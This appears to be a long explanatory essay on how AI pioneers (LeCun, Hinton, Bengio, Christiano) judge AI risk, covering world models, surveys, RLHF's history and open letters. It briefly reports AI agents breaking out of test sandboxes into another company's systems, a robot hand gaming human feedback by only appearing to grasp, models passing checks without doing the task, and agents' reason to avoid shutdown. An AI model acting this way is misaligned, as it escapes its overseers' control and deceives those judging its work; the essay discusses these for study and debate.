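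LeCun's other main reason is that an AI agent must predict the consequences of its actions, which he says language models cannot do. He made this argument in a February 2026 speech, described in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, and pointed out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do. The argument is persuasive about the physical world but less so about computers. Five months after the speech, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, which would have been difficult without predicting what at least some of their commands would do.

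LeCun wants to replace language models with "world models", which learn how the world changes. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because there are only so many words. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and a model that tried to predict each pixel would waste effort on the movement of every leaf. LeCun's design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts a summary of what comes next. One part of the network turns the present scene x into a summary s(x), and another part, P, uses this and a possible action a to predict the summary of the following scene y:

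P(s(x), a) ≈ s(y)

Training reduces the difference between the two sides, so the network can learn to omit the leaves and keep the approaching car. The designers also have to prevent the network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make its predictions trivially correct. Once trained, the system can try out several actions in P before it takes one.

### Safety as an engineering problem

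LeCun accepts that machines will eventually be more intelligent than people but denies that they will therefore want to be in charge. People compete for dominance because evolution gave them the drive, and he thinks engineers can simply leave it out of machines.

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with a fixed component that assigns a penalty to every predicted situation. Training cannot alter this component, and the agent looks for the actions with the lowest predicted penalty. Designers could set a very high penalty for injuring a person. The agent would then avoid such actions because of how it plans, whereas a language model only learns from examples which answers people prefer.

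The design is safe only if the predictions are accurate and the cost function covers everything that matters. The cost function also depends on summaries the network has learned for itself, so the system must recognise an injury before it can avoid one. These problems are versions of Bengio's objection that designers cannot state goals precisely enough. LeCun may be able to solve them, but according to The News he has given no definite date for his first world model, so his safe system, like Bengio's, is still only a promise.

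LeCun's view of safety implies that researchers are responsible for designing their systems properly and supervising them. He called the recent incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable" and blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which the company tested the agents. In his view, the duty falls on whoever builds and runs a particular system, and inventing the underlying method adds little to it.

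He also thinks that researchers and executives should stop frightening people. He told Forlini that it was "incredibly destructive" for the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to say that AI could kill everyone. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* gives another reason, that fear leads to laws that small companies and open-source developers cannot survive. If LeCun is right about this, he has the same duty to speak as Hinton does. Two founders can therefore both do their duty while giving the public opposite advice, and neither one's sincerity is evidence that he is right.

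LeCun's remark that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is less reassuring than he intended, because Bengio and Stuart Russell have been warning about machines that follow their instructions in ways nobody wanted. LeCun can reply that better sandboxes would have contained those agents, and they probably would have. His critics expect more capable agents to find weaknesses that the engineers have missed.

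### From Meta to his own company

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research lab, and left in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said staying had become politically difficult. He said Mark Zuckerberg supported his work on world models, but the people Meta had hired for its new superintelligence group cared only about language models.

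LeCun is executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun therefore has a financial interest in persuading people that language models are a dead end and that well-designed AI is safe.

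That interest did not create his opinions, since he was already expressing them in 2024, when he was a senior employee of Meta. Meta had its own reasons to play down the dangers of AI. But motives are a weak argument on either side. LeCun says many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and pays great attention to extinction risks. Bengio's laboratory gets more money if governments are worried. Hinton has no company to promote, though his reputation now depends partly on his warnings.

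### Where the founders disagree

The disagreement about timing matters most, because if language models stall well short of human intelligence, engineers will have years to develop something safer. Bengio doesn't think they will stall. In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that progress had exceeded researchers' expectations and that some people were still in denial about it.

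LeCun and Bengio also disagree about where dangerous goals come from. LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. But Bengio's argument doesn't depend on such a wish, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. To answer him, LeCun must show that his cost component would reliably outweigh that reason, and nobody has tested this on a system capable enough to be dangerous.

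Finally, Bengio and LeCun worry about different people. Bengio told CBS News that AI could serve terrible goals, either its own or those of the people using it. A safe design doesn't prevent the second case if the AI obeys a malicious owner, and it doesn't stop a rival from building an unsafe one. LeCun is more afraid that a few companies will control the systems through which everyone gets information, so he wants many open models that anyone can modify. Openness reduces that danger but makes misuse harder to prevent.

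LeCun and Bengio agree about the technology itself more than their public statements suggest. Both think that companies are building the wrong kind of AI and that a safe kind is possible, and each leads an organisation that is trying to build it. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the wrong kind will become in the meantime.

### Six interviews with three founders

*Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the founders' opinions. Bojić searched two long public interviews with each man for passages on 48 topics, which he grouped into seven themes. He rated a theme "high" for a founder if he found more than 15 passages on it, "moderate" for 5 to 15, and "low" for fewer than 5 or for a largely dismissive treatment.

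Hinton and Bengio both scored high on existential risk, misuse, regulation, and personal feelings such as regret or a duty to warn. LeCun scored low on misuse and personal feelings, and high only on the benefits of AI. Hinton's interviews contained 28 passages on existential and long-term risk. LeCun's contained only five, and he did not accept in any of them that extinction was a real danger. All three expected AI to bring great benefits for health and science, and were concerned about algorithms that manipulate people. Bengio estimated in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in 5–20 years, and shortened this to 2–10 years in 2025.

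These ratings show what the founders talk about, which depends partly on what interviewers ask them. Bojić did not adjust for the length of the interviews, though one of Hinton's was a television segment and one of LeCun's lasted over two and a half hours. He did all the coding himself, so nobody checked whether another reader would classify the passages the same way. No passage needed a new topic, which he takes as confirmation that his list was complete, but it could also mean that he read the passages to fit the topics he already had.

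Bojić had planned to compare a recent interview with an older one for each founder, but both of LeCun's interviews date from 2024, so they cannot show whether his views changed when he left Meta. Bojić also proposes several new rules, such as a "compute passport" that companies would need before training a very large model. He introduces these as his own ideas, but in his conclusion he describes Hinton and Bengio as urging them. Readers should not take them for the founders' policies.

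His main conclusion, that policymakers should not treat "expert opinion" on AI risk as a single thing, is sound. But counting passages cannot show which expert is right.

### Building a system and forecasting its effects

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists use AI in nearly every part of their work but are still in short supply, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Hinton has since admitted that he gave too much weight to image analysis, which is only one part of diagnosing disease.

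Hinton's forecast combined a claim about technology with a claim about hospitals. He was an authority on the technology, and that claim was at least roughly right, although the software's wide use does not prove that it outperforms doctors. The claim about hospitals depended on what radiologists do all day, which he had no special reason to know. Forecasts of catastrophe combine claims in the same way. The founders know a great deal about whether neural networks will become more capable. Whether people will then lose control also depends on how companies compete, what governments forbid and how well people secure computer networks.

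The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the subject follows regular patterns and the expert has had many chances to learn from mistakes. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had such chances for decades when they trained networks, because they could see whether each network had learned its task, but no one has had practice at predicting whether humans will lose control of AI.

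*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on an online forum, weighs the founders' record. They were right about neural networks when most of the field was not. The essay suggests that they may have been right for the wrong reason, because they chose these networks for their resemblance to the brain, which probably does not explain why the networks work. A commenter objected that the brain's abilities were a good reason to imitate it. The founders also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023, but so did almost everyone else. The essay concludes that their opinions deserve more weight than most people's, but that any one expert deserves less weight on this subject than on most others.

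This seems right, and it applies to LeCun as much as to Hinton. In early 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. He can say that a correct answer is not the same as understanding, but he had predicted that the models would not learn even the correct answer.

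### Huang's charge and Hinton's bus

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, takes a much harsher view of Hinton's record. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026, according to Constantin. He also said Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity was not based on science.

The first statement is false. Hinton predicted for decades that neural networks would work, and Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run them. Hinton has also erred in the opposite direction from his radiology forecast, as when he believed superintelligence was 30 to 50 years away. Huang has a better case about the percentage. Nobody has calculated it from the frequency of past disasters, because there are none to count, so it only reflects how worried Hinton is after thinking about the problem.

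Hinton replied in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents communicating with each other as science fiction, and that it had now happened.

The bus example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a 10% risk is small enough to ignore. It does not rebut Huang, who doubts the 10%, because it assumes that figure. But the exact number matters less than Huang implies, since few people would board a bus with even a 1% chance of crashing. To justify doing nothing, Huang would need good evidence that the risk is tiny. However, the example understates the drawbacks of caution, because passengers can usually take the next bus, whereas slowing AI would delay any medicines it might help to discover.

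Huang has the most obvious commercial interest of anyone in this dispute. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he can sell more chips if AI grows quickly and governments restrict it less. Nvidia has also invested in LeCun's company, so the two best-known critics of the warnings have a financial connection. Still, Erik Gordon, a business professor quoted by Axios, thinks Huang is a sincere optimist. Huang and LeCun disagree about the other side's motives. Huang suggests that companies are encouraging fear to sell cybersecurity products, while LeCun calls the talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

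### How to count three opinions

An outsider who cannot judge the technical arguments might try to combine the founders' opinions using Bayes's rule. The rule works with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it weren't.

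The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each founder's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, and multiplies the odds by 3, while LeCun's dissent divides them by 3. If all three men reached their judgements independently, the result is

1/9 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 1/3

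which is a probability of 25%. But if Hinton's and Bengio's warnings rest entirely on the same evidence, they count only once:

1/9 × 3 ÷ 3 = 1/9

The probability then stays at 10%, exactly where it started.

The real case is somewhere in between. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds within months of ChatGPT's release, and Hinton's argument about identical copies helped persuade Bengio. But Bengio also has his own reasons, which concern agents and their goals. If his warning multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the result would be about 14%. LeCun is not fully independent of the others either, since he began his career in Hinton's group and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs.

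The factor of 3 is also open to question. A warning is informative only if the person would probably have kept quiet had the evidence been weaker. Hinton and Bengio gain some credibility here because they changed their minds, even though doing so called the value of their life's work into question. A warning or a dissent should barely change the odds if the person would have made it regardless of the evidence.

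The result also depends on which experts the outsider includes. Michael I. Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley and another pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Counting him as a second independent dissenter would bring the 25% back to 10%, so an outsider who has heard of only three experts should find out what the others think.

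### What other researchers think

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round of a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016. AI Impacts published this round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake.

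Respondents to the survey estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. In the 2023 round the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

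Hinton's 10–20% is therefore an ordinary estimate among the researchers who replied, and LeCun's complete lack of concern is more unusual. This is a better reason to take the warning seriously than Hinton's Nobel Prize, and it weakens the suggestion that only eccentrics or people with something to sell are worried. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

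Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who did may be more or less worried than the rest. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. People at frontier laboratories are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, because their companies now publish less. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of such laboratories. One put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. The interviewers admit that they found people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

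Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. A 56-year gap between two nearly identical events is a reason not to treat the 10% median as a precise measurement.

The respondents to a large survey also may not have formed their opinions independently. Researchers read each other's papers and the same newspapers, and most of them had probably heard Hinton's warning before they answered in 2024. An extreme case is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reports the answers of 241 language models to a similar question. Developers train these models on much of the same text, including articles about earlier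 surveys, so the models' agreement with the researchers adds almost no evidence.

Like the founders, most AI researchers build AI, and surveying more of them does not make them better forecasters. Other studies try to correct for this by asking a wider range of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more if current trends continued. But they counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction. They judged that the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for addressing the risks.

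*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and people with a good record of predicting other events. The institute asks them for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. A good record on such questions would be more relevant evidence that someone can foresee a catastrophe than a prize for inventing a way to train networks, though it would not be proof.

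## Paul Christiano and RLHF: a safety method that also made AI more useful

Paul Christiano was already worried about AI when he did the work that made him famous, whereas Hinton and Bengio began to warn about it long after theirs. In 2017, as a researcher at OpenAI, he led the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. He wanted it to make AI easier to control. Five years later the method helped turn language models into a mass-market product, and some people who share his worries think he made the danger worse.

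### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, the reward. In a video game the score is already there. But as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out, it is not clear how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A formula that is only roughly right often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Their method learns the formula from people's choices, in three steps that repeat:

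1. The system tries things out. A person watches two clips of what it did, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The system practises on its own and learns to do whatever earns a high score from the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a score, R, and the two scores determine the probability that a person will prefer clip 1:

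P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1, for example, the probability that the person will choose clip 1 is about 73%. Chess ratings predict game results in a similar way. Training then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability if the person chooses clip 1, or to lower it if she chooses clip 2.

The reward model saves people a lot of time because they have to judge less than 1% of what the system does. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from less than an hour of one person's judgements. The researchers had needed two hours to write a formula for the same trick.

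With a language model, people compare two answers to the same question. Developers usually train the model on good example answers first. During the third step, they penalise it for differing too much from the original model, because otherwise it may learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

The method teaches a system to do what looks good to the people judging it, which may not be what they want. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* explains that the researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Researchers can fix this kind of problem only if someone notices it.

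### Why it counted as safety research

In that announcement, Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". They called it representative of the work of OpenAI's safety team. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers collaborated on the project, referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems might cause accidents.

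But Christiano and colleagues also wrote in their paper that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning. So they foresaw that their method could be useful, and Christiano has not claimed to be surprised that it was.

Christiano (2023) gives his reasons for working on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He recalls believing that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to fail once AI did things that people could not evaluate, and he wanted to work on remedies. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Another was iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to break a hard question into parts they can check. Both required a practical way to learn from expensive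 human judgements, and most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought there wasn't one.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

An attempt in mid-2017 to apply the method to language models did not look promising enough to continue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first such project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind and worked on the method until it seemed ready to use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

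In January 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a set of models it had trained in this way. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had learned to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions, while InstructGPT had learned to answer it. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release.

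Developers have since altered every part of the method. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to written principles, so people make far fewer judgements. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the main model directly to make preferred answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use software to check whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Rewards based on these checks produced much of the reasoning skill of OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025).

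By 2026 developers commonly combined several of these techniques. Automatic checks are inexpensive to run and hard to sway with flattery, but somebody has to write them, and a model can learn to pass a test without doing the intended task, so they bring back some of the difficulty that RLHF was meant to remove.

### Days, weeks or months

In 2023, Christiano made what he called wild guesses about his effect on AI progress. He thought his work at OpenAI had put him among the top 100 people accelerating it, though not the top ten. He estimated that he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

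Christiano weighed this downside against several benefits. Researchers could now test their ideas about failure on real systems, including systems that learn to mislead the people judging them. They also had the software and experience they needed to try debate and similar schemes. He added that most fields make progress by fixing simple problems first. He concluded that the early work had been worth doing, but denied that every improvement to RLHF helps with safety.

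He also argued that slowing AI down by withholding the method would have achieved little, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they saw what it could do. One reader replied that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush. Christiano's argument is weak as a general defence, because it would excuse almost any acceleration, and it assumes that nobody would use the extra time well.

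The most detailed objection came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He also recalled defenders of RLHF once telling him that the work might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would have done it.

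Christiano answered that he had always expected others to develop RLHF eventually, and that the value was in having it sooner. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was designed as a conversational assistant and was much easier to try than earlier models, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

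OpenAI released one model trained on highly rated answers and a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the successor only modestly better, though the two may also have learned from different data. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult and threaten its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and Habryka took the result as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot without it. Another explanation raised in the discussion was that Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly.

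Habryka seems to have the better case on why companies wanted the method. A firm worried about its reputation cares more about a model's worst answer than its average one, and ordinary tests reveal little about the worst. But Christiano was right to ask how large the effect could be relative to everything else. Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2–5% of it, and Christiano did not dispute that. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

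By the end, two people who had seemed to disagree completely were arguing about weeks and months. Whether even a few weeks were worth it depends on what safety researchers gained. Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and related schemes to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Much of the research that RLHF was supposed to make possible had to wait for larger models anyway. He found this the most convincing argument against the value of his work, since he could have spent the time on something else until others developed the method.

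### If someone else would have done it

Hinton's "normal excuse" implies that a person's work changed nothing if someone else would have done it. One reader used the same reasoning against Christiano, arguing that his work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which he thought was the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering.

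An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose that a researcher publishes a method two years before a rival would have done. The method causes one unit of harm in its first year of use, two in its second, three in its third, and so on as more people adopt it. Ten years after she publishes, the total is

1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55

Without her, the method would have been in use for only eight of those years:

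1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36

On this reasoning, she is responsible for the difference of 19 units, not all 55. That is far more than the three units of harm in the first two years, because every later stage of adoption also comes two years early. The same subtraction applies to any good the method does. So Christiano is consistent when he counts both the benefits and the harms of RLHF only for the amount of time he sped it up.

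The calculation fails when several people could each have done the work, which is a version of the problem of many hands. For example, five laboratories might each be able to develop a method by the same date without the other four, but if none of them worked on it, the method would arrive ten years later. Removing any one laboratory would change nothing, so their individual shares add up to zero, even though together they brought the method forward by ten years.

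Economists can divide such a total using the Shapley value. They imagine the laboratories joining in a random order and credit each with the difference it makes when it joins. The first to join accounts for all ten years and the rest for none. Each has a one-in-five chance of being first, so each gets two years. This is a reasonable way to share responsibility, but it is a convention about fairness and doesn't show what any one laboratory changed.

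The opposite error is to count the same effect several times. If a product needs a good model, a good interface and powerful chips, the people behind each can claim all the credit for its success. Christiano suspected Habryka of making this error. He said that if GPT-3, Google's decisions and everything else that drew money into AI were given comparable credit, their effects would add up to far more than the total there was to explain.

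Even when a method has a single inventor, nobody can observe how long others would have taken to develop it. The evidence about RLHF is mixed. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had trained systems on human comparisons by 2012, though on much simpler tasks, so the idea was available. But if most experts thought it impractical, they were unlikely to try it soon.

Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued against the work. This is a good objection, because a researcher can't excuse his work by pointing to a likely replacement whom he could have persuaded not to do it. Anthropic had its own RLHF team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

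The replaceability argument is therefore most useful for prompting an estimate. People who rely on it should say how long the delay would have been and who would have filled the gap, as Christiano did. They should also expect others to discount their estimate, because they benefit if it is low. The argument is only about how much difference a person made, so it can't show whether he acted recklessly, which depends on what he knew at the time.

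### A safety researcher in government

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent evaluator METR. In early 2024 the American government was looking for someone to run tests at its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees had threatened to resign if he got the job. They feared that the institute would become less objective because of his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

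The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, and a reader quoted in the online discussion *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment* doubted that these sources worked at NIST. In April the government appointed Christiano Head of AI Safety anyway, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. An Ars Technica article, reposted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, mentioned critics who thought his estimate of a 50% chance of "doom" was speculation that had no place in a scientific agency.

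The worry about objectivity had some basis, because NIST's authority comes from measuring things impartially, and a person who expects disaster may choose tests designed to find it. But NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of advanced models, especially tests of abilities that matter to national security. Other people can repeat a test and dispute the result, which they cannot do with a forecast of disaster. A less obvious conflict was that he would judge models whose developers relied on a method he had helped invent.

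In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had tested one model from each company. Christiano's government job gave him better access to the companies' models than most outside researchers have, but the arrangement was voluntary, and the institute could not stop a release or control what else the companies did with the models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from the title. NIST's website still listed Christiano under his old title that November.

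### Asking every author

The RLHF paper appeared in 2017 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every author to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their research on society. The rule followed a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and others, and it spread the duty to consider these effects from a few prominent people to the whole field.

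*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 papers from the 2020 conference. They averaged 169 words and discussed benefits more than harms. About 10% of papers in effect declined to provide a statement, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. The rules allowed this if authors thought the requirement did not apply to them. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, one of the year's most consequential papers. Its researchers took the exercise seriously, but OpenAI still sold access to the model.

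In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements closely. The most common subject was efficiency, in 30% of them, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% mentioned effects on employment. The study's list of eleven kinds of impact does not include loss of human control over AI. Some researchers used a version of the replaceability argument in their statements, writing that their method only improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. Researchers could say this about almost any paper, but many small improvements can add up to a large one.

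Authors had little reason to do better, because the organisers had told them that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. In a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements, and they tended to regard the task as a burden. Still, Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had investigated the ethical issues thoroughly, and thought one year with little guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea.

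NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a question in a longer checklist. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its current handbook that they need not include a section on broader impacts, but should still consider potential negative effects on society. Under the 2025 instructions, which *FormCoach* (2025) reprints, the organisers reject papers without the checklist, but generally not for answering "no" to a question. The conference's code of ethics bars research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal, and NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's publication status for violations.

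Some authors now do very little. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answered "no" and explained that it had not addressed negative impacts. That is at least honest, and may be enough for the subject. The justification in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) only describes the study. Publishing the checklists may encourage more care. NeurIPS prints the checklist with each accepted paper, and ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the same practice for conferences on language technology.

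For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. Many believed that their research affected society only through products, so they left the consequences to the product teams. But those teams often did not tell the researchers how their work would be used, and sometimes ignored their warnings. One junior researcher worried that people would misuse a face-swapping program but kept quiet so as not to spoil a manager's excitement. Another researcher found that a product team had built a model into new features before the paper describing its limitations came out.

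RLHF is a hard case for any rule of this kind. In its checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to point out a "direct path" from their research to a harmful application. Habryka's complaint is about an indirect path, in which a method makes AI more pleasant to use, the product attracts investment, and the investment speeds up a race. Christiano and his co-authors could have completed the checklist conscientiously in 2017 without mentioning this indirect path.

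## Open letters by famous researchers, and the critics who asked whose warnings count

The race that Habryka feared involves several companies, so no researcher can stop it by changing her own plans. Since 2023, people who worry about it have often signed joint statements instead. Hinton, Bengio or both signed five of the six main ones, and the sixth came from employees of the laboratories.

| Statement | Who signed | Request | Traceable result |
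|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and over 30,000 others | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Heavy press coverage; no laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among more than 350 people | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | The president of the European Commission quoted it in a speech |
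| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, among more than 50,000 people | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Press coverage; no ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories | The American government should support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |
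| Paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and senior laboratory scientists, among 22 authors | Governments should monitor automated AI research and prepare to limit it | None clear so far |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and about 400 scientists in all | An international body should set containment standards and record serious incidents | None clear so far |

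The largest signature totals are approximate. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, gives 31,810 signatures in *FLI Open Letters*, while other accounts give more than 50,000. In the letter's first days, pranksters added fake signatures, including one for LeCun. The organisers of the May statement confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

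### How a letter works

Famous names get a letter into the news, as Einstein's did for the manifesto of 1955. Fortune (2023) began its report on the pause letter with Musk and Wozniak, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) singled out Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. Celebrities attract readers but know no more about AI than those readers do, so the letter's credibility depends on the experts who signed it. The coverage then gives officials a reason to act, because a minister who already wants a new law can cite the signatories, while one who doesn't will have to explain to reporters why the experts are wrong.

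Organisers who want many signatures keep the text short, because each added claim gives someone a reason to refuse. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It leaves out how likely extinction is, what would cause it and what anyone should do. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could therefore sign it with Bengio, who two months earlier had asked their companies to stop training larger models.

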